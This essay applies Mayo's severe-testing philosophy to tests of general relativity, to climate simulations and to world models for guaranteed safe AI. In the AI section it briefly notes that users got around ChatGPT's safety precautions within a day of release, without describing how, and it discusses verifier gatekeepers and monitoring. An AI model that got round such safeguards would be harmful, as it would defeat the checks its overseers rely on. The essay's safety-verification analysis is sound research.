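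In *Response to Howson and Laudan*, Mayo (1997) thought it was Laudan who had changed the subject. Duhem had asked which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, and she believed philosophers had turned to choosing between large theories because they had given up on his question too early.

Alan Chalmers went further in *Error and Inference*, a 2010 volume of exchanges edited by Mayo and Spanos. He argued that even a low-level experimental law cannot pass a severe test, because it might hold in the experiment and fail elsewhere. Scientists who kept only what had passed would be left with "some very low-level, and extremely qualified, statements". He proposed that they accept a theory if it fits a wide variety of unconnected phenomena without having been adjusted to fit them, since such success would otherwise be a coincidence. Alan Musgrave also wanted a weaker standard. According to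 Adam La Caze's review of the volume, Musgrave urged Mayo to give up her inductive ambitions and become a critical rationalist. Critical rationalists follow Popper in accepting the theory that has best survived criticism, without claiming that the evidence shows it to be true.

Mayo replied to Chalmers in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* that one can always attribute a hypothesis's success to an unnamed rival. Someone who reasoned this way would reject true hypotheses as readily as false ones, and so could never recognise a true one. The same reasoning would also defeat Chalmers's own argument from coincidence. She added that if a theory's successes really would be an amazing coincidence were it false, the theory has passed a severe test.

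Chalmers also pointed out that a successful theory survives as a special case of its successor, as Newton's does within Einstein's. Mayo answered that nobody can accept both theories in full, because they contradict each other. Physicists kept Newton's theory for weak gravity and low speeds, where it had passed its tests. Critical rationalists ask only that a theory be the best tested so far, but such a theory may still be badly tested.

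Mayo argues that data warrant the aspects of a theory that experiments have probed. The words "if the claim were false" in S2 then refer to specific errors, such as a wrong value for the deflection of light, and no longer to the catch-all. This makes severity calculable again, but Mayo has to grant Laudan that the eclipse did not severely test general relativity as a whole. She thinks that is the right verdict on the evidence of 1919. In a 2009 book, Chalmers moved towards her view, accepting that one can sometimes divide a theory into tested and untested parts.

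### Turning rival theories into numbers

From 1920 to 1960, general relativity was the best-tested theory of gravity, yet physicists now remember those decades as a time of stagnation. After 1960, theorists produced many rivals that could also fit the three classical tests (the bending of light, the orbit of Mercury and the loss of frequency by light leaving a gravitational field). Physicists responded by designing the *parameterised post-Newtonian framework* to avoid accepting general relativity too early.

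The framework covers *metric* theories, which treat gravity as the curvature of space-time. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, as in the solar system, all these theories lead to the same equations, except that the values of ten numbers in them depend on the theory. An experiment that bounds one of these numbers therefore tests every metric theory at once, including those nobody has written down.

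The parameter γ measures how much a mass curves the space around it. At the Sun's edge, light bends by

(1 + γ)/2 × 1.75 arcseconds

In general relativity, γ is 1, and a γ of 0 gives the Newtonian deflection. The 4-inch telescope's result from 1919 corresponds to a γ of 1.26 with a standard error of 0.21. In 2003, Bruno Bertotti and colleagues published a measurement about 9,000 times as precise, using radio signals that passed close to the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft.

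| Parameter | What it measures | Value in general relativity | Measured value and standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ | How much mass curves space | 1 | 1.000021 ± 0.000023 (Cassini, 2003) |
| η | Whether a body's own gravitational energy changes how it falls | 0 | −0.00002 ± 0.00011 (lunar laser ranging, 2018) |

The best-known rival, the Brans–Dicke theory, adds a second field to gravity and has an adjustable constant ω. In this theory,

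γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω)

With ω = 5, γ would be 0.857. A larger ω brings γ closer to 1, which is how the theory could fit the older data. Subtracting two standard errors from the Cassini result gives a lower bound of 0.999975 for γ, which rules out every version of the theory with ω below about 40,000.

The second parameter shows how an untested part of a theory can suggest the next experiment. In the 1960s, the physicist Kenneth Nordtvedt found that in the Brans–Dicke theory a body's own gravitational energy affects how it falls. The Earth has more of this energy for its mass than the Moon does, so the two would fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates, and the Moon's orbit would shift by about 13 metres times η. Astronomers have timed laser pulses to the Moon and back since 1969, and their measurements now limit the shift to about three millimetres.

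The bounds are also linked, because in the simplest metric theories η = 4β − γ − 3, where β describes how the gravity of several masses combines. Given this relation, the two measurements in the table put β within about 0.00006 of 1, its value in general relativity.

Physicists also learned that measuring the loss of frequency in light leaving a gravitational field could not favour general relativity over other metric theories, because they all predict the same loss. Solar-system tests do not cover very strong gravity, but the discovery in 1974 of a pulsar orbiting another star gave physicists a way to study it. A theory by Nathan Rosen predicted that the orbit would slow down, but it was speeding up. General relativity and the Brans–Dicke theory both survived, though Mayo stresses that physicists did not take the result as reliable evidence for all of general relativity.

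### Roberts's recipe for rivals

Mayo's reply to Chalmers works against critics who never specify the rival theory, but Roberts specifies one in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*. It can be built for any theory whose tests have all taken place within some region of space and time. The rival adds a new field that has no noticeable effect when it is weak but upsets the original theory's predictions when it is strong. The field is weak throughout the tested region, so the original theory would have passed all its tests even if the rival were true. The rival is genuine because it makes different predictions elsewhere. The original therefore fails S2, and the same construction works against any law that is supposed to hold everywhere.

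The history of Newton's theory shows that such rivals need not be contrived. Smith writes in *Closing the Loop* that by 1887 no scientific theory had undergone more extensive or more stringent testing. Three decades later, general relativity was replacing it. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory would still have passed almost all of those tests, because the two theories agree to within the measurement precision of the time. Nobody in 1887 could have named this rival. Astronomers had relied on Newton's theory to explain the irregular motion of Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the theory predicted, but they failed to explain Mercury's motion in the same way.

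Roberts also applies the argument to the post-Newtonian framework. Its ten parameters are meaningful only if gravity obeys the Einstein equivalence principle, which includes the claim that how a body falls does not depend on what it is made of. The conclusion that the true theory lies in some small range is therefore a conjunction of eleven claims, one for each parameter and one for the principle. Mayo holds that the principle has passed severe tests. In 2022, results from the French satellite MICROSCOPE showed that titanium and platinum fall alike to about one part in 10¹⁵. But Roberts points out that such experiments test particular materials in our part of the universe, and that the principle could still fail for other kinds of matter or in distant regions.

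A Bayesian can dismiss such possibilities by giving them a low prior. Mayo does not use priors, so she can only limit her claim to the materials and conditions tested.

Roberts goes too far when he doubts that anyone can severely test even a claim about how much the Sun bent starlight in 1919. He argues that an unseen cloud between Earth and the stars might have acted as a lens, and that nobody can rule out every such cloud. But a cloud would be unlikely to produce shifts that shrink with distance from the Sun as gravitational shifts do, and even less likely to do so again at later eclipses with different stars.

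Roberts's remedy is to call a test severe relative to stated background assumptions. To stop people from choosing assumptions that would make any test look severe, he accepts only those that let scientists measure something new and that conflicting measurements could show to be wrong. The equivalence principle qualifies because different methods of measuring γ could have disagreed and have not. Roberts admits that nobody can calculate an error probability for this check. The check also does not protect against a failure outside the region where scientists took the measurements.

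### Whether tested parts add up to a tested whole

A whole theory is never better tested than its least tested part. Suppose someone joins general relativity to the claim that a certain drug makes rats lose weight. A measurement of starlight does not test the claim about rats, so Mayo gives the conjunction minimal severity.

It can be worse tested than any of its parts. Suppose two water plants each take 100 readings, and each reports that its true mean is above a bound set 1.645 standard errors below its sample mean. Each report has a severity of 0.95, and reports of this kind are wrong 5% of the time. An inspector who concludes that both plants are above their bounds is wrong if either report is. If the errors are independent, this happens

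1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

of the time. With ten such reports, the inspector would be wrong 40% of the time. Dr Hack's search through 20 groups of patients produced false findings by the same arithmetic.

Mayo's own rule does not reflect this loss. Roberts reports that it requires a test of a conjunction to have a low error probability under each way the conjunction could be false. Suppose both sample means are 152, which puts both bounds at 150.36. If the first plant's true mean were exactly 150.36 and the second plant's were far higher, both samples would reach 152 only 5% of the time. The conjunction therefore keeps a severity of 0.95. But this calculation treats the bounds as fixed in advance, when the inspector took both from the data and could have been wrong about either. A Bayesian with flat priors gives the conjunction a probability of 90.25%, which matches the inspector's record and is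 the figure that anyone relying on both claims at once should use.

For measured quantities, this loss of confidence is easy to correct. To be 95% confident about all ten post-Newtonian parameters together, physicists must widen each interval from about 2 standard errors to about 2.8. No similar correction works for parts of the theory that nobody has tested, such as the equivalence principle in distant regions, or for the ways separately tested parts might affect one another.

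### Relying on a theory beyond its tests

Many users do not need the whole theory. A navigator correcting for the bending of a radio signal at the Sun's edge can use the bound on γ, which fixes the deflection to within 0.00006 arcseconds in any metric theory.

Chalmers argued that scientists who enter a new field must assume that their theory holds there. Mayo allows them to use the theory if it has passed a severe test or if their conclusion would stand even if the theory were false. To estimate the mass of the pulsar found in 1974, for example, astronomers can rely on points on which all viable theories of gravity agree. They can also repeat the calculation with the largest departures from general relativity that those theories allow.

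This protects the estimate only against rivals that someone has formulated. A user who needs a theory to hold under untested conditions can conclude only that the prediction is good if the theory still applies there. A Bayesian can assign a probability to the theory still applying, but that probability is a judgement about the catch-all, and many physicists in 1887 would have given Newton's theory a very high one. Otherwise the user has to test the theory under the new conditions. In 2015, physicists did so for the waves and black holes in Laudan's question, when they first detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes and found that the signal agreed with general relativity.

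## Severe tests of climate simulations

Nobody can test a forecast for 2100 under that year's conditions before deciding what to do about emissions, so climate scientists rely on simulations. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells at each time step. It represents clouds and other processes smaller than a cell with simplified formulas containing numbers that modellers can adjust. Much of the underlying physics passed its tests long ago, but the results also depend on these formulas, the method of calculation and a very long computer program.

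### Checking a simulation for known errors

Parker's *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens* (2008) proposed applying Mayo's account to computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, her central question is what entitles us to conclude that a simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis of interest were false. To answer it, modellers need a list of the standard ways simulations go wrong and, for each, a check that would probably expose the error. Parker complained that much evaluation is "little more than side-by-side comparison" of simulation output with observations.

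Such a comparison can miss even a simple mistake. Suppose a cup of tea starts 60 degrees warmer than the room and cools at an hourly rate equal to its current excess over room temperature. After an hour the excess is 60/e, or 22.07 degrees. A program can approximate this by cooling the tea in short steps, with a fixed rate within each step. A second program has a typing error that multiplies the cooling rate by 0.95 instead of 1.

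| Length of step | Correct program | Faulty program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 20.92 (error −1.15) | 22.11 (error +0.04) |
| 3 minutes | 21.51 (error −0.56) | 22.67 (error +0.60) |
| 1.5 minutes | 21.79 (error −0.28) | 22.94 (error +0.87) |

With six-minute steps, the faulty program fits a thermometer reading far better than the correct program does, because its coding error almost cancels the numerical error from the long steps. Shorter steps expose the fault, but only because we can calculate the exact answer. Otherwise we would see only that the faulty program's results converge to 23.20 degrees. In the companion paper *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation* (2008), Parker trusts a check with shorter steps less than a check with a different method of solution, since runs that differ only in step length are more likely to share their errors.

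Nobody has an exact solution to the equations of a climate model. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes a way to test the program without one. The modeller makes up a solution, puts it into the equations, and works out the extra heating or cooling that would make it exactly right. When the program runs with that extra term, it should return the made-up solution, with errors that shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. In some cases, such checks can practically eliminate the uncertainty from coding and numerical errors.

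Checking that a program solves its equations correctly can't reveal a structural error, which is a fault in the equations themselves, such as a poor formula for clouds. To find structural errors, modellers have to compare the simulation with the world, and their choice of data matters a great deal.

Parker's *Climate Science* (2024) shows how a search for particular errors can severely test the claim that the world was more than 1.0°C warmer in 2020 than on average in 1880–1899. The usual analyses of thermometer readings put the rise at about 1.3°C. Critics suspected that the growth of towns around weather stations had distorted the readings, or that researchers had corrected them in a biased way. Berkeley Earth, a group whose founders shared some of these suspicions, reworked the data with its own methods and found much the same warming. Well-placed stations did not differ significantly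 from badly placed ones. Another team used no land thermometers but fed air pressure and sea temperatures into a weather model, which gave a similar rise in land temperatures. Parker concludes that the claim has passed severely, and that a rise of at least 0.7°C would be well warranted even if the uncertainties were twice as large as estimated.

### Two periods of warming

Forecasts are harder to test in this way, and in 2011 the philosopher Joel Katzav argued that climate scientists hardly tried. *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?*, by Judith Curry, quotes his article at length. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, had based its confidence in the models on their physics and on how well they reproduced past climate. Katzav objected that a model's accuracy does not show how severely it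 was tested. A model's fit to data that modellers used to adjust it, like the cubic's fit to four die rolls, is no reason to trust its forecasts.

He used two periods of warming to show what a better test would be. The models behind the IPCC's fourth report (2007) already reproduced the warming of the late twentieth century fairly well. Their successors could be expected to do the same, so reproducing that warming would not be a severe test for them. The older models did not reproduce the warming of the late 1930s and early 1940s well, so a new model that did would have passed a harder test.

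Katzav follows Popper in calling a test severe if the model is likely to fail it given background knowledge, meaning everything scientists assume apart from the model itself. In his example, that knowledge comes from the record of older models. Mayo asks instead how probable a worse fit would have been if the particular claim under test were false. A test can meet Katzav's definition but not Mayo's if a team keeps the best of 20 versions of its model, much as Dr Hack kept the best of 20 groups of patients. The older models still give no reason to expect a match, but the search could easily produce one, though Katzav's rule against adjusted fits excludes this case.

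Some of the early warming may have come from natural fluctuations in the oceans. A simulation produces its own fluctuations, which happen at different times from the real ones unless modellers force it to follow the observed ocean temperatures. So a very good model could miss the early warming in most of its runs, and a poor one could match it by luck. The early period is the better test of the two, but a single match or failure would still be modest evidence.

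In 2013 Katzav applied Mayo's own definition of a severe test to the IPCC's statement that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since 1950. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) had compared the temperature record with 19 simulations that included only the sun and volcanoes, and with 58 that also included human causes. Only the second group reproduced the recent warming. As Parker reports, Katzav thought this did not rule out that greenhouse gases had caused somewhat less than half of the warming. The IPCC's estimates of how much the climate varies by itself came largely from models. If the models produce too little of this variation, simulations without human causes will fail to match the record even if natural variation caused much of the warming.

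Jones and Ricketts (2016), in *The climate wars and "the pause"*, reply that Katzav lists other possible causes, such as cosmic rays, without testing them. But on Mayo's account, those who make a claim must show that their tests would have exposed its flaws. Parker gives Katzav a better answer, which is that the best estimate of warming from greenhouse gases is larger than all the observed warming, because other pollution has cooled the planet. For greenhouse gases to have caused less than half of the observed warming, the evidence from models, temperature records and ancient climates would all have to be badly misleading.

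### A test of gradual against step-like warming

Jones and Ricketts also tried to carry out a severe test themselves. On one hypothesis, greenhouse gases warm the air gradually and natural variation adds noise. On the other, the oceans absorb most of the heat and release it in bursts, so that temperatures rise in steps. They devised six tests:

- whether steps in the temperature record coincide with known shifts in ocean and atmosphere
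- whether similar steps appear in simulations
- whether the steps or the trends between them account for more of the warming
- whether relations between local variables, such as rainfall and maximum temperature, change suddenly
- whether sea level, rainfall and other variables show steps at similar times
- which statistical model describes the record best.

They conclude that steps describe the warming clearly better than trends do. In 58 of 107 simulations, for example, temperatures step up between 1996 and 1998, as they did in reality. Across the simulations, sudden shifts account for 43% of the variation in total warming up to 2005, and the trends between them for 13%. They see no conflict with the theory of global warming, since the steps add up to a long-term rise, and they would expect warming to pause for some years at a time.

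The variety of tests is a strength, as it was with Mayo's scales. But steps can fit a gradual rise very well, and four equal steps account for 94% of the variation in a perfectly straight line. Jones and Ricketts recognise that fit alone isn't enough to choose between steps and a trend. In one record, the squared errors add up to 2.6 for a straight trend and 2.4 for steps, which they consider too close to decide.

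Condition S2 requires knowing how often the six tests favour steps when the warming is really gradual. Researchers could find out by running all six on artificial records that combine a steady trend with realistic natural variation. The summary of results in the 2016 paper gives no such rate, so the severity of the test is unknown. A third possible explanation is a shared outside cause, since over half of the simulations show a step in the same three years and natural fluctuations in separate simulations have no common timing. One candidate is the recovery from the cooling that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

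### Errors that cancel and parts that nobody can isolate

The faulty tea program has a counterpart in climate models. The IPCC's 2021 report estimates that greenhouse gases have warmed the world by 1.0 to 2.0°C since the late nineteenth century, and that aerosols, small particles mostly from burning fuel, have offset part of this. In one hypothetical model, greenhouse gases add 1.3°C and aerosols take away 0.2°C, while in another the figures are 1.9°C and 0.8°C. Both give a past warming of 1.1°C, so we can't tell them apart by the global average. If greenhouse warming then doubled and the aerosols disappeared, the first model would give 2.6°C of warming and the second 3.8°C.

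Scientists can distinguish some causes of climate change by their patterns. Greenhouse gases, for example, warm the surface but cool the upper atmosphere. But the detailed patterns usually come from climate models, so a faulty model can also distort this check. Forecasts also face Duhem's problem, since a mismatch may come from errors in the observations, as the climate science blog RealClimate (2013) points out. Because of this problem, Katzav (2011) concluded that scientists need independent grounds for the other assumptions behind a forecast before they can test it severely. Scientists lack such grounds for many climate processes.

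Climate scientists cannot sample the future. They have only one Earth to study, and instruments have covered most of it for only about 150 years. The closest they can get to testing a model on new conditions is to compare old forecasts with what happened later. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, cites a 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues, who found that models dating back to the 1970s had predicted quite well how temperature would rise with greenhouse gases. Nobody could have fitted those models to temperatures that had not yet occurred. Their success is good evidence about the overall response to greenhouse gases within the range of warming seen so far, but much weaker evidence about rainfall in one region or about a climate several degrees warmer.

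### Probabilities or only possibilities

Katzav and Dethier disagree about what to infer from a collection of models. In its 2013 report, the IPCC fitted a normal distribution to the models' results for one fairly high emissions scenario. The central 90% of that distribution ran from 1.4 to 3.1°C of further warming by the end of the century. To allow for errors that the models share, the IPCC gave this range a probability of at least 66% instead of 90%. Katzav thinks scientists should typically say only that such a range of warming is possible, and perhaps rank some possibilities as more remote than others.

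Dethier replies that every scientific model contains simplifications, and that this alone is no reason to distrust its results. Astronomers treat planets as points and still calculate their motions well. He argues that if climate models could show only what is possible, studies of past warming could show only that humans have possibly contributed to it. He compares possibilities to rounded numbers. A scientist may round the final answer for policymakers, but rounding at every stage of a calculation introduces errors.

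Katzav replied in 2025, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, that he had never objected to simplification. Scientists need to know how a model's flaws affect its results before they can tell what its past successes imply about its forecasts, and their main tool for finding this out is the model itself. The resulting probabilities are therefore unreliable to an extent that nobody can quantify. His example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Around 2010, models could produce a collapse of these currents in this century only if they were given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates for past collapses. The models' success in reproducing global temperatures gave no reason to trust them about the currents.

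The IPCC's adjustment shows how much can depend on judgement. If the true uncertainty is also normal, lowering the probability of the range from 90% to 66% means the spread is 1.7 times that of the models. The chance of more than 4°C of warming then rises from 0.04% to 2.5%. Lowering the range's probability one more category on the IPCC's scale, to 50%, would raise that chance to 8%. Parker notes that one could ask why the panel went down one category and not two. The choice makes little difference to the middle of the range, but it matters a great deal to someone preparing for the worst case.

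Agreement among models doesn't settle the matter either. Parker points out that the few dozen models in use share so much that they may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent ones. Suppose 12 independent models all predict that summers in some region will get drier. If each were right half the time, they would be unanimous only once in 2,048 cases. If each were right 95% of the time, they would be unanimous in 54% of cases, but they would be unanimous just as often if each were wrong 95% of the time. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence against middling reliability but no evidence against a shared error. An error statistician would need a separate severe test to rule out a shared error.

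Dethier is right that the answer has to vary from case to case, and his examples of success are real. Katzav's argument is strongest for extremes and sudden changes, where models have known faults whose effects are unknown and there is no record of forecasts to check. It doesn't justify treating every result as a mere possibility. A planner has well-tested grounds for expecting further warming if emissions continue, but not for relying on an estimate of 0.04% or 2.5% for the chance that warming will exceed 4°C.

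## What severe tests of a safety world model's parts would look like

Engineers can pour water on a warehouse floor and see whether a robot still stops where their model predicts, whereas climate scientists can't yet check their predictions for 2100. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using models like the engineers' to decide whether an AI system may act. They want AI systems to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they argue that testing the AI system alone isn't enough, because testers can miss a failure. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

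Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a warehouse robot, the specification might be that it always stops at least 0.2 metres short of a person. The world model would then have to cover the robot's brakes, sensors and software, and the people around it.

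Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The last column below adds what testers would still have to check.

| Level | World model | What remains to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Nobody has stated a claim to test |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
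| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, checked for whether it takes human-made models seriously enough | Its predictions, and the human-made models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Each mechanism in the models |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they follow from the laws of physics | Whether the materials and starting conditions are as stated |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

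A model can reach a high level without being well tested. A level 4 model of a robot could follow rigorously from mechanics and still use the wrong friction for a wet floor, which engineers have to measure.

### Cheaper proofs and unchanged assumptions

The verifier's work is becoming much easier. Formally verified software has withstood sustained attacks by testers, even when it ran on a manned helicopter, but the effort of proving software correct used to grow steeply with the size of the system. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the British research agency ARIA's programme of the same name, Ammann expects AI to change that.

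The same progress has changed the programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would soon be able to do much of this work. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for the plan has gone into tools for building models and checking proofs. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is starting with cybersecurity.

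That is a sensible place to start, partly because proofs about software need only a small world model. A proof that a program can never crash with a memory error assumes that the chip executes its instructions as specified, but it needs no assumptions about floors or pedestrians. Proofs about power grids and medical devices, which the programme hopes to reach later, need many more assumptions, and speeding up the verifier does not show whether they are true. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs scale up, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

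### Claims that can fail

"The world model is accurate" is too vague to test severely, for the same reason that the 1919 eclipse could not test all of general relativity. Testers need *component claims*, each about one part of the model, with a number or limit that an experiment could contradict. The table gives one such claim for each main part of the warehouse robot's world model.

| Part | Component claim | How it could be false | Test likely to expose this | What a pass would warrant |
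| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical dynamics | At least 99% of stops from 2 m/s end within 1.5 m | Wet floor, heavy load, worn brakes | Brake repeatedly under the worst permitted combination of these | The limit, for conditions no worse than those tried |
| Sensors and actuators | The scanner detects a standing person at 1.75 m or more, and the brakes engage when commanded | Dark clothing, glare, a dirty lens, a sticking valve | Have people who want the robot to fail choose the targets and faults | A detection rate for targets no harder than those |
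| Software | Braking starts within 0.2 seconds of a detection | A busy processor, or a chip that differs from the one in the proof | Overload the processor, and compare the real chip with its formal model on the same random instructions | The time limit, up to the load tried |
| Human behaviour | Nobody steps into the robot's path less than 1.75 m ahead of it | Workers run, or cut in closer once they trust the robot | Record workers for months and stage fire drills | The limit, for similar workers and buildings |
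| Limits of use | The robot shuts down when floor, light or load leaves the tested range | It doesn't measure the condition that matters, or reacts too late | Push each condition past its limit without warning the operators | Detection of the kinds of change tried |

The claim about limits of use keeps the other claims from being applied too widely, since passing a test on a wet floor doesn't justify trusting the model on an icy one. Ammann proposes run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations still fit the model. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why accurate prediction may not be enough for this. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the safety case for a vehicle depends on what happens to that vehicle when visibility gets worse. Testers can find out by reducing visibility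 themselves and keeping everything else the same.

Human behaviour is the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model instead list everything a person might do, and that the verifier prove safety for every item. This can work for a robot, because people can walk only so fast. It works much less well for an AI system that gives financial advice. A list of everything people might do with the advice would include ruinous decisions, so the verifier could prove very little. Shortening the list would require a well-tested claim about what people won't do, and it is hard to say what experiment would provide one. Component claims therefore suit machines with physical limits better than systems that affect the world by influencing people.

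### Looking for behaviour outside the predicted set

Testers can check claims about physical parts by *conformance testing*. The model predicts a set of possible behaviours, and testers look for a real behaviour outside that set. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) describes this as a search for starting conditions and inputs that make a model and the real system behave very differently.

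Let Y(k) be the set of outputs that the model allows at time step k, such as all the positions the robot might have reached. The model is *reachset-conformant* if

Y_real(k) ⊆ Y_model(k) for every time step k and every permitted test

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from a model to the real system if and only if the model's predicted set contains everything the real system can do. For example, if every position a robot can reach lies inside the predicted set, and no position in the set touches a person, then the robot will not touch a person. But testers cannot observe everything the robot could do. They can only check whether each measurement lies inside the set, so a single measurement outside it would refute the claim that the set contains every reachable position, but even a thousand inside would not prove it.

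The check also has to match the specification. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this check, which tests each moment separately, from *trace conformance*, which requires the model to be able to produce the whole recorded sequence. Suppose a model allows a robot either to stay parked all day or to move all day. A robot that parks and then sets off passes the first check, because the model allows both "parked" and "moving" at every moment. It fails the trace check, because the model can't produce a day that contains both. A specification such as "once parked, the robot stays parked" needs the trace check.

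A pass is stronger evidence when the testers are better at finding faults, which can be measured by planting some. If someone secretly weakens the brakes of ten robots and the testers find only four, a clean result on an eleventh robot is weak evidence that its brakes work. Mayo checked her scales in a similar way, using one-pound books.

### A robot's stopping distance

Suppose the warehouse robot travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. The model predicts a stopping distance of

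0.2v + v²/(2 × 2.5)

At 2 metres per second this is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.20 metres. The scanner detects people from 1.75 metres and the specification requires a gap of 0.2 metres, so the robot must stop within 1.55 metres. To allow for error, the engineers add a margin to the prediction and claim that at least 99% of stops end within that total.

They expect a wet floor and a full load to be the worst permitted conditions, so they test 25 stops under both. The average stopping distance is 1.36 metres. Individual distances are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 0.05 metres, so the standard error of the average is 0.05/√25, or 0.01 metres.

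A margin of 0.30 metres puts the limit at 1.50 metres. If exactly 99% of stops ended within that limit, the true mean would be 2.33 standard deviations below it, at 1.384 metres. The average of 25 stops would then have been above 1.36 metres about 99% of the time, so the claim has a severity of 0.99.

| Margin | Limit | Wet, loaded stops beyond the limit, if their true mean is 1.36 m | Severity of "at least 99% end within the limit" | Can the verifier prove safety at 2 m/s? |
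| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 m | 1.30 m | 88% | practically 0 | yes |
| 0.20 m | 1.40 m | 21% | practically 0 | yes |
| 0.30 m | 1.50 m | 0.3% | 0.99 | yes, for 99% of stops |
| 0.40 m | 1.60 m | practically none | practically 1 | no |
| 1.00 m | 2.20 m | practically none | practically 1 | no |

The claim is false at the two smallest margins, although the verifier can use it to complete the proof. At the two largest, it passes the test easily but is too weak for the proof. A wide margin makes the model easier to trust, and the engineers could keep a margin of one metre by limiting the robot to about 1.2 metres per second, if the margin also holds at that speed. The lower speed would make the robot less useful.

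The choice of conditions matters more here than the number of stops. Suppose stops on a dry floor average 1.20 metres with the same standard deviation. A thousand of them would probably all end within 1.40 metres, even though one in five loaded stops on a wet floor does not. The dry stops would hardly ever expose the fault, so they test the claim about wet floors with almost no severity.

The figure of 0.99 also depends on the engineers' assumption of a normal distribution, which let them draw a conclusion about one stop in 100 from only 25 stops. If they drop that assumption and count only that all 25 stops ended within 1.50 metres, the severity is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 0.22. Raising the severity would require many more stops, and testing claims about rarer failures would require even more.

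### A real brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied conformance testing to a car brake. They recorded its pressure and torque during eight stops from 100 kilometres an hour, with the brake hot or cold, wet or dry, and in one case corroded. An ordinary model that predicts a single curve, fitted to six of the stops together, did badly across these conditions, with a mean squared error for pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to a single stop.

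They then let six quantities in the model vary within limits, and calculated the limits that made the predicted set as small as possible while still enclosing all the measurements from the six stops. The calculation guaranteed that the set would enclose those six, so they did not test the model. The other two stops could have fallen outside the set, and both fell inside. But a model that enclosed only half of all new stops would have passed this check a quarter of the time. Both were also dry stops under fairly ordinary conditions, so they were unlikely to expose a fault.

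Lützow and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the set will enclose a new stop. On average, it is at least

1 − (number of limits calculated) / (number of test stops + 1)

With six limits and six stops, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. A 95% guarantee would take 119 stops and would apply only to future stops like those tested. Lützow and colleagues say that their few stops only demonstrate the method, and that a useful guarantee would need many more stops under more varied conditions.

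They also changed the software so that the controller corrects the pressure twice as strongly. In the next recorded stop, pressure rose faster than the old set allowed, and the measurements were outside the set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. So the old model failed a test it could have passed. The team widened the limits until the set enclosed the new stop. Like a respecified statistical model, the new set then needs to be tested on new data.

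### Good predictions from a bad map

Brake engineers know roughly which equations to write down. For more complicated environments, developers may have to use a learned world model, at level 1 or 2. Two experiments show how such a model can predict very well and still be wrong about the world that produced its data.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks' navigation also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

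Checking the next turn is a weak test because many wrong maps allow the same turn. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. In Mayo's terms, the program's score meets S1 but not S2.

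They propose two better tests. The first is whether the network accepts the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same intersection. The second is whether it accepts at least some different onward journeys after two routes that lead to different intersections. For the second test, the journeys have to be long enough to reveal a difference between the intersections, and a single turn often isn't.

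In the second experiment, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, accounting for over 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different nonsensical formulas, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass.

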